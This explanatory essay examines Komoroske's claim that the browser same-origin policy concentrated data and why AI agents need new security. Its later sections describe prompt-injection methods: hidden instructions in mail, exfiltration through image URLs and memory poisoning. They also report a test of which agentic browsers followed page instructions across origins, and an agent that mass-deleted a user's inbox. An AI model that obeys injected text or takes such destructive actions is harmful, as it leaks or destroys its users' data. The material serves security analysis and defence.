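# Alex Komoroske on the web's same-origin paradigm and why AI needs a new security model

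## The same-origin policy and what Komoroske means by the same-origin paradigm

Alex Komoroske, a former product director at Google, argues that the same-origin policy, a browser security rule from the 1990s, did much to concentrate personal data in a few large platforms. The policy stops scripts on one website from reading what another website holds. In *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet*, an essay for the online publication Every, Komoroske (2025) describes a wider pattern that he calls the same-origin paradigm, and warns that it will concentrate artificial intelligence as it concentrated social media. An AI agent (a language model that takes actions through tools, such as reading mail, browsing or buying) needs data from many services at once, and the easiest way to provide that data is to let one company hold all of it.

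Komoroske worked on browsers for years before he criticised them. Revolution.Social, a podcast that interviewed him, says he spent more than a decade at Google, working on advertising, Chrome and Maps. A speaker profile, *Alex Komoroske*, gives thirteen years, eight of them leading Chrome's work on the open web platform. He then ran corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe, and is now co-founder and chief executive of Common Tools. In Every's *Transcript* of a podcast interview from July 2025, he describes the company's product as a "fabric for your digital life", in which a user and a language model work side by side on the same private data. His company is therefore building the kind of alternative he recommends, which is a good reason to check his account of the existing system against the browser standards, though it doesn't count against his argument.

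### What the browser checks

WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, the part of the HTML standard that covers the subject, defines an ordinary origin by its scheme, host and port. The scheme is the `http` or `https` at the front of a web address. The host is the name of the server, and the port is a number that most addresses omit because the browser assumes a default. Two addresses have the same origin only if all of these match. Here is how some addresses compare with `https://mail.example.com/inbox`:

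| Address | Origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://mail.example.com/settings` | Same | Only the path differs, and the path doesn't count |
| `http://mail.example.com/inbox` | Different | Different scheme |
| `https://calendar.example.com/inbox` | Different | Different host |
| `https://mail.example.com:8443/inbox` | Different | Different port |

A company that runs its mail and its calendar on different hosts has two origins, and by default a script on one cannot read the other's pages. The standard also defines a looser unit, the "site", which ignores the port and groups all the hosts under one registered domain. The mail and calendar addresses are part of the same site.

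Suppose someone logs in to a bank and then opens a malicious page in another tab. The bank recognises the customer by a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with later requests to the bank. A script on the malicious page makes the browser request the customer's account page. In the classic version of the attack, the browser attaches the cookie and the bank replies with the account details. Because the two origins differ, the same-origin policy requires the browser to withhold the reply from the script. The browser also raises a security error if the script tries to read the bank's page in the other tab.

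The browser still sent the request, however. As the browser security engineer Frederik Braun explains in *Origins, Sites and other Terminologies*, websites can send requests to other origins but cannot, by default, read the responses. If the malicious page had asked the bank to make a payment, withholding the reply would not have stopped it, so banks need separate defences against forged requests.

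The policy has also always allowed pages to embed content from other origins. A page can show an image from another origin, but its scripts cannot read the pixels. It can run a script from another origin but cannot read the source text, though Braun notes that the script's side effects sometimes reveal information. It can display another site in a frame, a window within the page, but cannot access the frame's contents. A single news page can therefore contain one company's map and another company's advertisements. An embedded script runs with the full authority of the page that includes it. If a shop adds an analytics company's script to its checkout page, the browser lets that script read what the customer types there, because the shop chose to include it.

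Sites that want to share data can do so in several ways. Two open windows can exchange messages through the browser function `postMessage`, which WHATWG recommends for this. Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) lets a server lift the restriction on reading. When a script requests data from another origin, the browser adds a header with the script's origin. The server can reply with a header that allows that origin, or every origin. If the browser finds the required permission, it passes the reply to the script.

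OAuth, a standard for delegated access, works outside this check. Suppose a scheduling start-up wants to read a user's Google calendar. It sends the user to Google, where the user signs in and sees the permissions the start-up wants. If the user agrees, Google issues the start-up a token, which works like a revocable key. The start-up's servers present the token to Google's servers whenever they need calendar entries. The entries travel from server to server, so the same-origin policy doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply when two companies exchange customer records under a contract.

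Komoroske writes in the essay that "the isolation is absolute", and compares data in another origin to data on Mars. This overstates the policy. WHATWG more accurately describes origins as "isolated from each other to varying degrees". Komoroske's complaint still has some merit, because the server that holds the data has to send the CORS header, and OAuth access exists only where a company has built an interface for it. A user can agree to a transfer that the company offers, but can't make the company allow one it doesn't want.

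### One night or a slow accident

Histories usually date the policy to Netscape Navigator 2.02 in 1995, soon after version 2.0 introduced JavaScript. Once pages could carry programs, a program in one page might inspect another. Bebak, in *Web Browsers Take the Worse is Better Approach to Security*, traces the motive to cookies in particular. Browsers already tied each cookie to a domain, JavaScript could read cookies, and a hostile page that obtained a bank's cookie could take over the customer's session.

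Komoroske has given two accounts of how the paradigm began. In the essay it is "a quick fix the Netscape browser team implemented one night in the 1990s", a version that Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech's Data Monopolies* repeated. In the podcast he describes a gradual development instead, telling Every that the model "grew up as an accident". In his account, the web at first kept no state, and a server gave everyone who made the same request the same answer. Then cookies arrived, and browsers had to decide which addresses should get a cookie back. The domain was the easiest choice. When JavaScript and local storage followed, browsers used the same boundary for them.

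The record supports Netscape's role, the decade and the link with JavaScript, but it doesn't establish that the work took a single night. The essay names neither an engineer nor a date. The podcast version fits better with what specialists have written. In *Principles of the Same-Origin Policy*, the browser security researcher Adam Barth (2011) describes a web security model that evolved to meet the needs of new applications and to correct earlier mistakes. But the podcast groups together things that have different rules and dates. Cookies follow looser rules than scripts do, since one cookie can cover a domain and all its subdomains, and browsers adopted local storage only in the late 2000s, long after the policy was in place.

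The two tellings can both be true if the night's work produced only the first check on scripts. But "accident" understates Netscape's intent, because the company was responding to a definite threat. Navigator 3 also included an experimental alternative called data tainting, which was off by default. With it on, when a script tried to read a window from a different domain, the browser would ask the user whether to allow it. Only the strict boundary survived. Komoroske's argument depends little on this history, because the rule would have the same effects on where data ends up whether it was made in haste or with care.

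### From a rule about reading to a paradigm

Komoroske's argument depends on the policy's limited scope. The policy governs who may read data, but not what an origin does with data once it has them. Suppose a user uploads a bank statement to a budgeting site. The browser will stop unrelated sites from reading the statement out of that page, but it won't stop the budgeting site from sending the statement to an advertiser, because the policy permits sending data to other origins. The site's servers can also pass on a copy without the browser detecting it. A site can restrict its own pages' connections through a mechanism called Content Security Policy, but the site chooses those restrictions, and they don't apply to its servers. Privacy law and contracts may forbid the transfer, but the browser doesn't enforce them.

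This gap troubles Komoroske. He says in the podcast that a new site is safe to visit because it knows nothing about the visitor, but once the visitor has entered some data, "it can do whatever the hell it wants" with that data. In *Bits and Bobs 6/24/24*, an instalment of his weekly notes, Komoroske (2024) gives an example in which nobody breaks the same-origin policy: someone asks an assistant what a family trip to Tokyo might look like, the assistant consults an outside service, and the person starts getting emails from an airline about sushi restaurants.

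According to the essay, giving an app access to a user's photos means saying "I trust whoever controls this origin, now and forever". That holds for data the service has already copied, because revoking its access doesn't delete those copies. But a user can stop the service from seeing anything new by revoking an OAuth token or withdrawing the app's permission.

Komoroske's clearest definition of the wider idea comes from the notes for 22 April 2024. There, in Bits and Bobs (2024), he gives the "same origin model" four characteristics:

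- Each origin's data stay separate from every other's.
- A new origin starts with no data about the user.
- Data flow freely within an origin, with no further permission prompts.
- An origin can choose to export data to another, though by default none can see another's.

Most of Komoroske's definition restates how browsers behave. The exception is the free flow of data within an origin, which results from having security checks only between origins. By including it in the definition, Komoroske turns a limit of the browser's policy into a principle of software design, which he can then look for elsewhere.

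Komoroske also finds the same-origin paradigm on phones. In the same notes each app counts as an origin, and the essay lists Instagram and Uber alongside Amazon and Google as separate worlds. The phone's operating system separates apps by sandboxing them. It gives each app private storage, stops other apps from opening it, and makes an app ask before using shared resources such as the camera or the photo library. Traditional desktop programs instead read and write files in a common file system, so several can work on one document. Komoroske offers the common file system to Every as his main example of an alternative, but grants that it makes installing software more dangerous, since a malicious program can read the files too.

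The comparison between browsers and phones holds up in part. Both control what crosses into an app or site, and neither tracks the data afterwards. But app stores review what they distribute, whereas anyone can put up a website, and in a note in the index page *origin model*, Komoroske calls apps an extension of the web's model that lacks its frames. The historical claim is weaker. In the essay, Komoroske writes that Netscape's fix "somehow" became "the invisible physics of modern software", but he doesn't explain how. He shows that phone sandboxes resemble the browser's rule, not that they descend from it, and operating systems had their own reasons to keep programs apart.

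Komoroske also often uses "origin" to mean something closer to a company than to anything the HTML standard defines. A browser treats `mail.google.com` and `calendar.google.com` as two origins. When Komoroske talks about the data that Google already has, he treats Google as a single holder, whose accounts and servers connect the mail to the calendar.

### How the view developed

Komoroske's notes use the phrase "origin model" from 11 March 2024 (*origin model*) and "origin paradigm" from 6 May (*origin paradigm*). By August he was objecting that the model was "too coarse". Operations within an origin are safe and easy, he argued, but anyone who shares data across the boundary has to judge the danger alone (Bits and Bobs, *The same origin model is too coarse*, 2024).

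The podcast and the essay brought the argument to a wider audience in July 2025. Both added the "iron triangle", his claim about which powers a safe system can combine, and the podcast introduced the name "contextual flow control" for his proposed replacement. On 9 September he gave the opening talk at O'Reilly's AI Codecon, a conference for software developers, as he told his mailing list, *komoroske-updates*. The talk is better evidence of his fears about AI than of his views on browsers. The slides that share its title, *Why Centralized AI is Not Our Inevitable Future*, never use the phrase "same-origin paradigm". In them he warns against a single assistant that holds all of a person's memories and singles out prompt injection, in which a language model follows text in a page, email or file as if it were an instruction.

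In his January 2026 notes, *Bits and Bobs 1/19/26*, Komoroske (2026) returns to the browser model and focuses mainly on its economic side. He criticizes aggregators, platforms that gather so many users and so much of their data that suppliers and new services must come to them. He argues that in the days of desktop software, the value lay in the program. He says the same-origin model then joined the program to the data, so anyone who built a useful service also acquired a "data fiefdom", whether or not they meant to.

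## Whether isolating websites created the large data platforms

Komoroske's case begins with what he calls the iron triangle. He claims that a system can safely combine only two of three things: sensitive data (such as emails and photos), network access, and untrusted code (software that nobody has decided to trust). For example, a stranger's program that can read someone's bank login and contact any server can send the login to a thief. The theft fails if the program can't read the login, can't contact a server, or comes from someone the user has good reason to trust.

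In the podcast interview with Every, Komoroske applies the triangle to existing systems. The web allows untrusted code and network access but not sensitive data, because an unfamiliar page starts with none. App stores allow sensitive data and network access but not untrusted code, since Apple reviews each app before anyone can install it. The third option is to allow untrusted code and sensitive data but not network access. Komoroske (2025), in *Bits and Bobs 4/28/25*, dismisses it because code without network access "can't do anything useful". That is too strong, since a photo editor works well offline, but it is true of software that books, buys or sends things.

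The mapping is simpler than the actual systems, so the triangle shows where a user has to trust someone better than it describes what each system contains. People type medical histories and tax details into websites every day, which means trusting the site, usually without checking anything. Phones sandbox apps and ask for permissions in addition to relying on review.

Komoroske treats permission to access someone's photos as all or nothing, even when the user has picked which photos to share, because it covers whatever the origin's owner later does with them. A company that bought the app's maker would inherit the same trust.

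This kind of trust makes every transfer between origins risky, and moving data by hand takes work. The essay gives the example of a traveller who has flights in an email account, hotel confirmations in an app, restaurant tips in a Google document and dates in a calendar. The traveller can copy details back and forth or let one service read everything. In the August 2024 notes, Bits and Bobs, Komoroske argues that people gradually simplify a task until it no longer crosses a boundary, and that the data usually end up on the side that already holds more. He calls this tendency data gravity. The service with the most data can do the most for its users, so it attracts more users and more data, a cycle he calls the aggregation ratchet.

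In the April 2025 notes, Komoroske concludes that under the same-origin paradigm, "more privacy means more centralization". Someone who won't give her data to a hundred small companies she knows nothing about ends up giving more of it to the one large company that already has most of it. Each of her choices is sensible, but if Komoroske is right, isolating sites more strictly would centralize data further.

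### The start-up and Google Calendar

Komoroske's own example is a choice between two scheduling tools. A start-up offers a clever new one, and Google Calendar has a similar feature. To use the start-up's tool, a person has to connect her calendar and wait while the tool learns her habits, and she doesn't know how well the company protects her data or how it makes money. Google already has the calendar. If she picks Google, Google learns little that it didn't know, whereas if she picks the start-up, a second company gets a copy. On this account she will choose the start-up only if:

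> benefit of the start-up's tool − benefit of Google's tool > effort of moving the data + risk of sharing them

The start-up can therefore lose even if it has the better product. Each month a user stays with Google, Google's tool has more of her data to use, so the start-up's product has to be even better to win her over.

How often this happens depends on the effort and risk involved, which Komoroske doesn't measure. OAuth has cut the effort of connecting a calendar to a few clicks. As for the risk, he tells Every that plenty of start-ups begin by asking new users to sync their Gmail inbox, and that "most people don't really care". If that's right, the risk puts off few users, and the start-up's main difficulty may be that Google can show its own feature to everyone who opens the calendar.

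Komoroske adds that the winners then leave many needs unmet. He says that when he pitched products at Google, colleagues asked how many new daily users to expect, and 50,000 was too few because they required 50 million. He calls the smallest market worth a company's attention its "Coasian floor". The floor rises as a company grows, because mistakes affect more people and staff spend more time coordinating. Only the owner of an origin can add features inside it, so features below the floor never appear there. In *Bits and Bobs 1/26/26*, Komoroske (2026) imagines a calendar that asks how much energy he has that day and, on bad days, shows only urgent tasks. He argues that a business selling this would first have to rebuild the whole calendar.

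Shipper objected that small start-ups would serve those 50,000 people anyway. Komoroske answered that start-ups can write the software, but the security model keeps them from the data. His answer is weak for this example because Google offers outside developers an interface to its calendar, and a developer could use it to build the energy-sensitive version with the user's consent. The answer is stronger where the data holder offers no interface or may withdraw the one it has.

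### What Techdirt's readers objected to

Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, fully accepted the causal claim. Almost two decades earlier, he had hoped that people would keep their data in one place and let services come to it. That didn't happen, and his article there called the same-origin paradigm the "architectural root cause." Many readers disagreed in the comments. Some criticized the secure hardware that Komoroske's remedy relies on, but several disputed the history and the causal claim, and most of their technical points are correct.

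A reader posting as "ivy" wrote that Amazon and Google could exchange data between their servers or through CORS, but don't "because they don't want to". Web standards allow both methods, since the same-origin policy doesn't govern servers and CORS exists to relax it. Brookings' *Data portability and interoperability* gives the example of email, where Gmail and Hotmail users can write to each other because both services follow a common protocol.

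Komoroske can reply that his definition always allowed an origin's owner to export data, and that he objects to the owner having that choice. In the April 2024 notes, Bits and Bobs, he describes the model as creating "a cave where the origin's owner can hoard things". This reply is fair, but it changes the claim to say that isolation gives companies the opportunity to hoard, while their commercial interests explain why they take it. The browser's rule is the same for every company, so it can't explain why one company opens an interface that another keeps closed.

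Another reader doubted that phone sandboxes descend from Netscape's rule and suggested they came from Unix, which protected people sharing a computer from one another. Android does reuse that protection, treating each app as a separate user with its own Linux user ID. Other readers said, correctly, that apps can exchange data when both support it. Android has a messaging system for this, and iPhones have a share menu.

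This doesn't undermine Komoroske's argument, which requires phones and browsers to have the same kind of boundary but not the same origin for it. It does weaken the claim that the boundary was a "historical accident". The reader who raised Unix also mentioned the Plessey System 250, a commercial computer from 1970 that isolated its processes. If engineers kept arriving at isolation independently, it looks more like the usual answer to the problem the iron triangle describes than like one team's hasty choice.

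The desktop is the hardest case for Komoroske's argument. The same reader recalled that Windows programs often worked together badly, even though no security barrier separated them and Microsoft promoted OLE, a method for placing one program's document inside another's. Two programs might be able to see each other's files, "but good luck" moving financial records between them. Microsoft also came to dominate the desktop even though programs there shared a file system. *SoK* (Landis, Bietti and Park, 2025), a study of security arguments in competition cases, cites the landmark 1998 antitrust case over Microsoft's bundling of its browser with Windows.

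Komoroske distinguishes between program and data. Microsoft's power came from controlling the software, and it didn't need to hold its customers' letters and spreadsheets, whereas Google does hold its users' mail. Isolation might therefore explain why companies now accumulate data, even if it doesn't explain why large companies exist. A simpler explanation is that web software keeps its data on the provider's servers. Google would hold its users' mail even if browsers had never adopted the same-origin policy. In his April 2024 notes, Komoroske separates server storage from isolation, placing data in a "3rd party server cage" and also in "the origin's cage", but he argues that isolation caused effects that server storage could produce alone.

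A reader called TKnarr thought the biggest obstacle was getting data into a format that the receiving program understands. *Interoperability and the DMA in Action* (2024), a study of developers who use data-portability interfaces, cites earlier research that similarly found data exported from Facebook largely useless for building a competitor, because they were too specific to Facebook and left out much of the wider network. Komoroske agrees in his April 2025 notes that a program's author, not its user, decides how the data are structured. He also expects language models to take over tedious programming, which would presumably include writing converters, though a converter can't bring over a user's friends who stayed on Facebook.

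Companies' support for common formats also depends on their incentives. One commenter observed that Microsoft supported Rich Text Format, a common format for exchanging documents, when WordPerfect led the market, and that a monopoly has little reason to do the same.

Komoroske concedes much of this. He tells Every that isolation is "a very reasonable and good security model", that older desktop software lacked it, and that data gravity is one driver of aggregation. The essay's claim that "every frustration with modern technology" goes back to this one choice is much stronger, and he doesn't defend it in the interview. In his April 2025 notes, he names the cost of writing software as another centralising force, along with services such as social networks and search engines that improve as more people use them. When he explains Facebook's early growth to Shipper, he doesn't mention origins.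 He says students at other universities wanted to be in the same network as Harvard, and each group that joined made the next keener to follow. That network effect would have worked without any friction between websites.

### Changing the law or changing the technology

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also starts from network effects, but in a 2021 white paper it blames companies and the law. It argues that regulators let dominant firms buy their competitors, and that those firms use computer-crime law, copyright law and their own terms of service to stop outsiders from connecting to their products. Power Ventures, for instance, ran a site where people could manage several social networks together using their own logins. Facebook sued, and EFF says the lawsuit chilled investment in the sector for a decade. The same-origin policy didn't stop Power, because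 its servers fetched the data, with the users' agreement.

EFF wants to weaken those legal weapons and to give companies new duties:

- **Data portability:** users could download their data or move them to another service.
- **Back-end interoperability:** people on a small social network could exchange messages and posts with people on a dominant one.
- **Delegability:** users could have outside software do anything on a platform that they can do by hand.

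The first duty would apply widely, while the other two would apply only to the largest firms, at least initially. *Technical components of interoperability* (2020) provides a scale that shows how much this would change. At the lowest level, users can connect an outside service to their account only with the platform's express permission, which is how OAuth access works now. At the next level, they can connect one without it.

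Komoroske would rather find a point of technical leverage than rely on regulation, which he tells Every has second- and third-order effects that nobody controls. When Shipper asks what single law he would pass as dictator for a day, he says he has never thought it through. He has reason to be wary, because a duty to share data doesn't by itself control what happens to the data afterwards. EFF admits that its proposals could make abuses more common without new safeguards, and it would bar recipients from collecting more than they need or exploiting what they collect. Those safeguards depend on someone discovering and punishing violations.

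But the companies he criticises can also use his reasoning. Apple has argued in response to antitrust enforcement that sending every iPhone app through its store protects users, which is the iron triangle's case for excluding untrusted code. Landis and colleagues call this a "vetting" concern, where the technology already permits a connection and the company decides whom to admit. In an "engineering" concern, somebody has to build something new, such as a link between two encrypted messaging services. They find that both kinds of argument are usually coherent and point to real risks, but that companies can still use them to shut out competitors. A regulator who accepted the triangle would still have to ask whether Apple needs to be the only one vetting apps.

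### Facebook's open years

Facebook came close to testing this question when it opened its users' data to outside developers. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) describes how, from April 2010, developers could collect data through an interface called the Graph API. Anyone who installed an app agreed to share their own data and, by default, their friends' data. The developer could receive the friends' birthdays, photos, check-ins, likes, and religious and political views, even if the friends hadn't installed the app. Facebook generally didn't vet developers beforehand, but had them tick a box promising to follow its rules.

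The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used this access to build psychological profiles of millions of voters. According to EFF, just over a quarter of a million people downloaded the app, thisisyourdigitallife, which also gathered data about their friends. Once the data had left Facebook, neither the company nor its users could get it back. Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook operations manager, told the UK Parliament that the company couldn't really see what data a developer held without access to the developer's storage.

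Komoroske's triangle predicts this failure. Facebook gave unvetted programs sensitive data and a network connection, and a permission screen couldn't control what they did with the data. The aftermath also fits his account. EFF writes that Facebook responded to the scandal mainly by locking outsiders out while it kept collecting data for its own use. This gave users some protection from outsiders but made Facebook's control of their data more exclusive.

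The case also counts against Komoroske. For about five years a great deal of data could leave Facebook with little effort, yet the company kept growing, to more than 2.2 billion monthly users by 2018. If people stayed mainly because their data was hard to move, some of them should have left. Mark Zuckerberg expected developers' access to bring more data into Facebook. In an email that Fortune (2018) dates to November 2012, he wrote that outside apps might benefit the world but would help his company only if their users "also share back to Facebook".

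Facebook also chose which developers to cut off from its data. Techdirt's *Good For The World, But Not Good For Us* (2018) describes an internal exchange from the day Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos. Staff proposed ending Vine's access to Facebook's friend data, and Zuckerberg replied "Yup, go for it." Facebook said that a litigant had cherry-picked the internal documents and that they lacked context, according to ITPro's *Published Facebook documents expose data sharing agreements, Android firmware exploits*. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop sharing friends' data, but the Justice Department alleged that dozens of favoured developers kept their access after April 2015, some until June 2018. Techdirt's Mike Masnick thought Facebook restricted access partly to improve users' trust. Even so, Facebook made these decisions one developer at a time, and the browser's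 rules played no part in them.

Komoroske could answer that Facebook was never truly open, since a developer who became a threat could lose access overnight. That is true, but EFF gives the same diagnosis. The episode is good evidence for his view that sharing data with strangers is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that isolation made Facebook large.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

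The EU's Digital Markets Act is a legal remedy that leaves the browser's boundaries unchanged. It requires certain large platforms to provide more data portability and interoperability, although CERRE's *Open Tech Platforms* (2026) finds that it mostly does not specify the technical and commercial mechanisms for doing so. If the interfaces work well and people move their data to smaller services in large numbers, then the platforms' control of those interfaces was the main obstacle. If people still refuse to trust small companies with their data, that would support Komoroske's account.

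A low number of transfers wouldn't show why users stay on a platform. Google and Facebook remain dominant even though they already offer what EFF calls "relatively robust" portability tools. Users may be afraid to share, but they may also find that the exported files are useless or that their friends haven't moved. Researchers would need to record whether people give up at the permission screen, during the import, or weeks later on a network where they know nobody. Personal calendars and notes would make the best test, because network effects matter less when one person can switch without persuading anyone else.

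The reverse experiment would leave the law unchanged and give users a reliable way to limit what a stranger's software does with their data. If people then shared data they had withheld, and small services grew as a result, distrust was holding those services back. If the large platforms responded by refusing to release the data, EFF would have the better explanation.

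## Whether AI agents need a new model or stronger walls between sites

Komoroske thinks AI makes the same-origin paradigm both more limiting and more dangerous. Language models make software so easy to write that people could have countless small, personal tools, but those tools are of little use without data that different companies now hold. An agent that can reach all of that data can also leak it. Komoroske therefore wants a new security model. Google's Chrome team and the security firm Trail of Bits would rather extend the existing one so that agents must also respect the boundaries between origins.

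### Cheap software and scattered data

In the essay, Komoroske calls the first change "infinite software". A parent could ask for a tool that tracks the children's dietary restrictions across several family calendars, even if no other family wants one. But each new tool starts with no data, and somebody has to decide whether to trust it. In *Bits and Bobs 9/2/25*, Komoroske (2025) adds that the cost of software used to help with that decision, because a developer who had spent a lot on an app had more to lose by cheating its users.

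Komoroske (2026) qualifies the premise in his later notes, *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26*, where he writes that maintaining software is harder than writing it, and that a project that looks 80% finished is only 20% of the way to something people can depend on. This makes a perfect tool for every need less likely, but the problem of trust remains because strangers' half-finished programs are no easier to vet.

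An assistant has the same need for data. One that sees only fragments of someone's calendar, email and documents gives generic advice, so Komoroske expects people to give one company all their data because that is easiest.

Products from 2026 partly support this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in AI agents, including products from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every agent could read pages as the logged-in user saw them, and six of the seven products saved the conversations to the user's account. An agent's maker can therefore collect information from sites it doesn't own. OpenAI's Atlas browser, for example, can read a bank's page while the customer is signed in. The next aggregator could be an agent maker that previously held little of this data.

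Other people kept control of the data themselves. OpenClaw, open-source software for running an agent on one's own computer, went viral in January 2026. According to Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026), millions of people now use it and similar programs to control what information they give a model. If the agent calls a hosted model, the text it reads still goes to that model's provider. Komoroske considers this far less risky than using a chatbot account. In *Bits and Bobs 9/29/25* (2025), he notes that OpenAI promises not to train on data sent through its developer interface, while ChatGPT's terms let it keep memories.

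OpenClaw's users avoided giving everything to one company, but they gave up a lot of safety. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents "useful, but insecure by default". They read untrusted material, continue tasks unprompted, accept add-ons from strangers, and often have access to files and passwords. The security specialist Jim Gumbley, quoted in *Fragments* (2026), knows of no proven safe way to run an agent with such broad permissions. Komoroske calls OpenClaw "catastrophically insecure". He also calls it the most interesting development in AI since ChatGPT, because so many people accepted the danger to have an assistant that works across all their data.

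### When text works like code

Komoroske's main security argument is that a language model makes all text "effectively executable". Web developers have long dealt with a simpler problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. SQL has a strict grammar, so software can reliably mark the input as data and the database won't run it. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so only a language model can interpret an email well enough to look for hidden instructions, and those instructions can work on that model too.

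The damage can also be permanent. Suppose an agent with access to someone's mail reads a message containing instructions to display a picture from an unfamiliar server. If the agent puts private information in the picture's address, the server's owner receives it as soon as the agent requests the picture. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. Text from an untrusted page could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory that would make it leak the user's later conversations through invisible images.

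The programmer Simon Willison gives a similar warning about what he calls the "lethal trifecta". As Penligent summarises it, an attacker can often make an agent steal from its user if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Komoroske's iron triangle has untrusted code where Willison has untrusted content. The distinction matters for ordinary software, since the pictures a photo editor opens don't normally control what it does, but it nearly disappears for an agent, because content can direct the agent's actions. The App Store's answer to the triangle therefore fails, because Apple can review a mail app before anyone installs it but can't review every email the app's agent will read.

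Both lists are about stolen data, but an agent can also do harm without sending anything out. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that OpenClaw mass-deleted the inbox of Meta's AI safety director, with no attacker involved.

Komoroske makes the same complaint about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. He tells Every that MCP's popularity shows how badly people want these connections, but that it doesn't address security beyond "a few kind of perfunctory OAuth dialogues". He likens Anthropic's first offering, a small set of approved integrations on an expensive plan, to an app store. But vetting an integration doesn't screen the data that comes through it. For example, if a company's website automatically turns customers' complaints into tickets and an agent reads them, any customer can write text that reaches the agent.

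Willison (2026) argued in September that the protocol makes it much easier to control which services an agent can reach, keep access keys away from the agent, and log what it does. These measures limit the damage that a deceived agent can do, but they don't stop a harmful instruction from arriving through a service the user has approved, so Komoroske's objection stands.

### One memory for everything

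Komoroske's second argument is that a chatbot can bring up private information in the wrong setting even without an attacker. He once used ChatGPT to think through a signing bonus. Six months later, he asked what it knew about him, and the answer included the starting salary at his company. He also imagines someone who confides in a chatbot about a colleague and later uses it in front of their boss, and he points out that a human therapist doesn't come to the office.

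Shipper replied that friends learn which secrets belong where, and that he would like several assistants, each with its own context. Komoroske liked the idea and suggested separate therapist and boss bots. But separate bots are a form of isolation, and they would have kept the salary out of an unrelated chat without any new security model. The example is therefore evidence against a single undivided memory, but only weak evidence against walls. The drawback of separate bots is that the therapist bot wouldn't know about tomorrow's difficult meeting unless the user mentioned it. Someone still has to decide which facts may pass between bots, which is what Komoroske would use contextual integrity for.

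Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw memories mix in several browsers. Their test pages gave a fictional Alice different favourite animals, and Perplexity's Comet later listed seven of them from past pages and conversations. They warn that false information could enter a memory in the same way. An agent that read a fake bank page might later give out the phone number on it as the bank's, even if the page contained no instructions.

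### Seven browsers tested

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who are computer scientists at the University of Washington, ran their tests by hand in late January and early February 2026. They built websites on two domains and checked whether each agent would read a frame from another origin, type into a page when the user asked, and follow instructions written on a page. They tested Atlas both with and without its more powerful Agent Mode:

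| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Types when the user asks | Followed the page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
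| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read one origin and type into another can carry data across the boundary for an attacker. The researchers demonstrated this theft in one browser, Atlas in Agent Mode. A page could take content from a frame inside it, and a frame, such as a malicious advertisement, could take content from the page around it. Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the same abilities but refused the researchers' simple instructions. In all four products, the protection the same-origin policy provides depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection.

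The other three browsers were safer largely because their agents could do less. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise the page. Edge's agent ignored frames but freely read tabs from other origins.

The study has limits. The researchers often couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or declined to, and a cleverer instruction might overcome a refusal. But their basic test made the attacker's job easier by having the user ask the agent to do what the page said. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include an end-to-end injection attack. The products change quickly, and Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study. The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now, though in an April FAQ Roesner and Kohlbrenner soften this to "proceed with caution".

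### Whether better models will fix it

Komoroske argues that improving the model's resistance isn't enough for security, because even a rare mistake is ruinous when the action is costly. He tells Every that an agent that is right 99.999% of the time still isn't viable if it can make a $5,000 purchase by mistake.

His example is weak. At that rate the agent makes one mistake in 100,000 purchases, so even if each mistake wastes the full $5,000, the average loss is five cents per purchase. A bank or shop could absorb that, and many purchases can be refunded. Data leaks are a stronger example, because leaked data can't be recalled and attackers try to cause errors. Someone who sends a hostile message to a million such agents would still expect ten successes. Komoroske makes this argument himself in his September 2025 notes, where he writes that injection comes from an adversary who adapts as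 the models improve.

Those notes also cite the attack success rate of about 11% that Anthropic published for its Claude for Chrome preview in August 2025. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. The 11% figure is too old to describe the models of late 2026, and any such rate depends on the attacks the testers tried. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, whose authors include researchers at Google and NVIDIA, accepts that defences inside a model can substantially reduce successful attacks. But it finds that persistent attackers still get through without much more effort, and it recommends treating the model as an untrusted part of the system.

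Komoroske also predicted in July 2025 that everyone in the industry would know about prompt injection in "six months or a year". He was right about the companies that build agents. In December, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) called prompt injection the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers, and OpenAI acknowledged that models would never be perfectly protected. In February 2026, Resilient Cyber's *Week of February 17, 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for publishing hard data on the problem and called for every vendor to be required to do the same. In August, Gibson and Laporte told their podcast audience in *Tokens in the Stream* (2026) that it might be unsolvable.

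Companies released the products anyway. In September 2025, Komoroske attributed this to executives, who he said will usually choose a team that promises every feature over one that says some features can never be safe.

### Extending the walls to agents

Chrome's designers accept that web content can deceive the model that plans an agent's actions, so they limit what that model can reach. Parker describes a system called Agent Origin Sets. Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket at an online grocer. A separate gate, which never sees untrusted web content, determines which origins are relevant. The agent may read the recipe site, and may read and act on the grocer's site. It can't open the user's bank site, even if the recipe page contains instructions to do so.

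A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's request and can block it. The critic receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, or completes a purchase.

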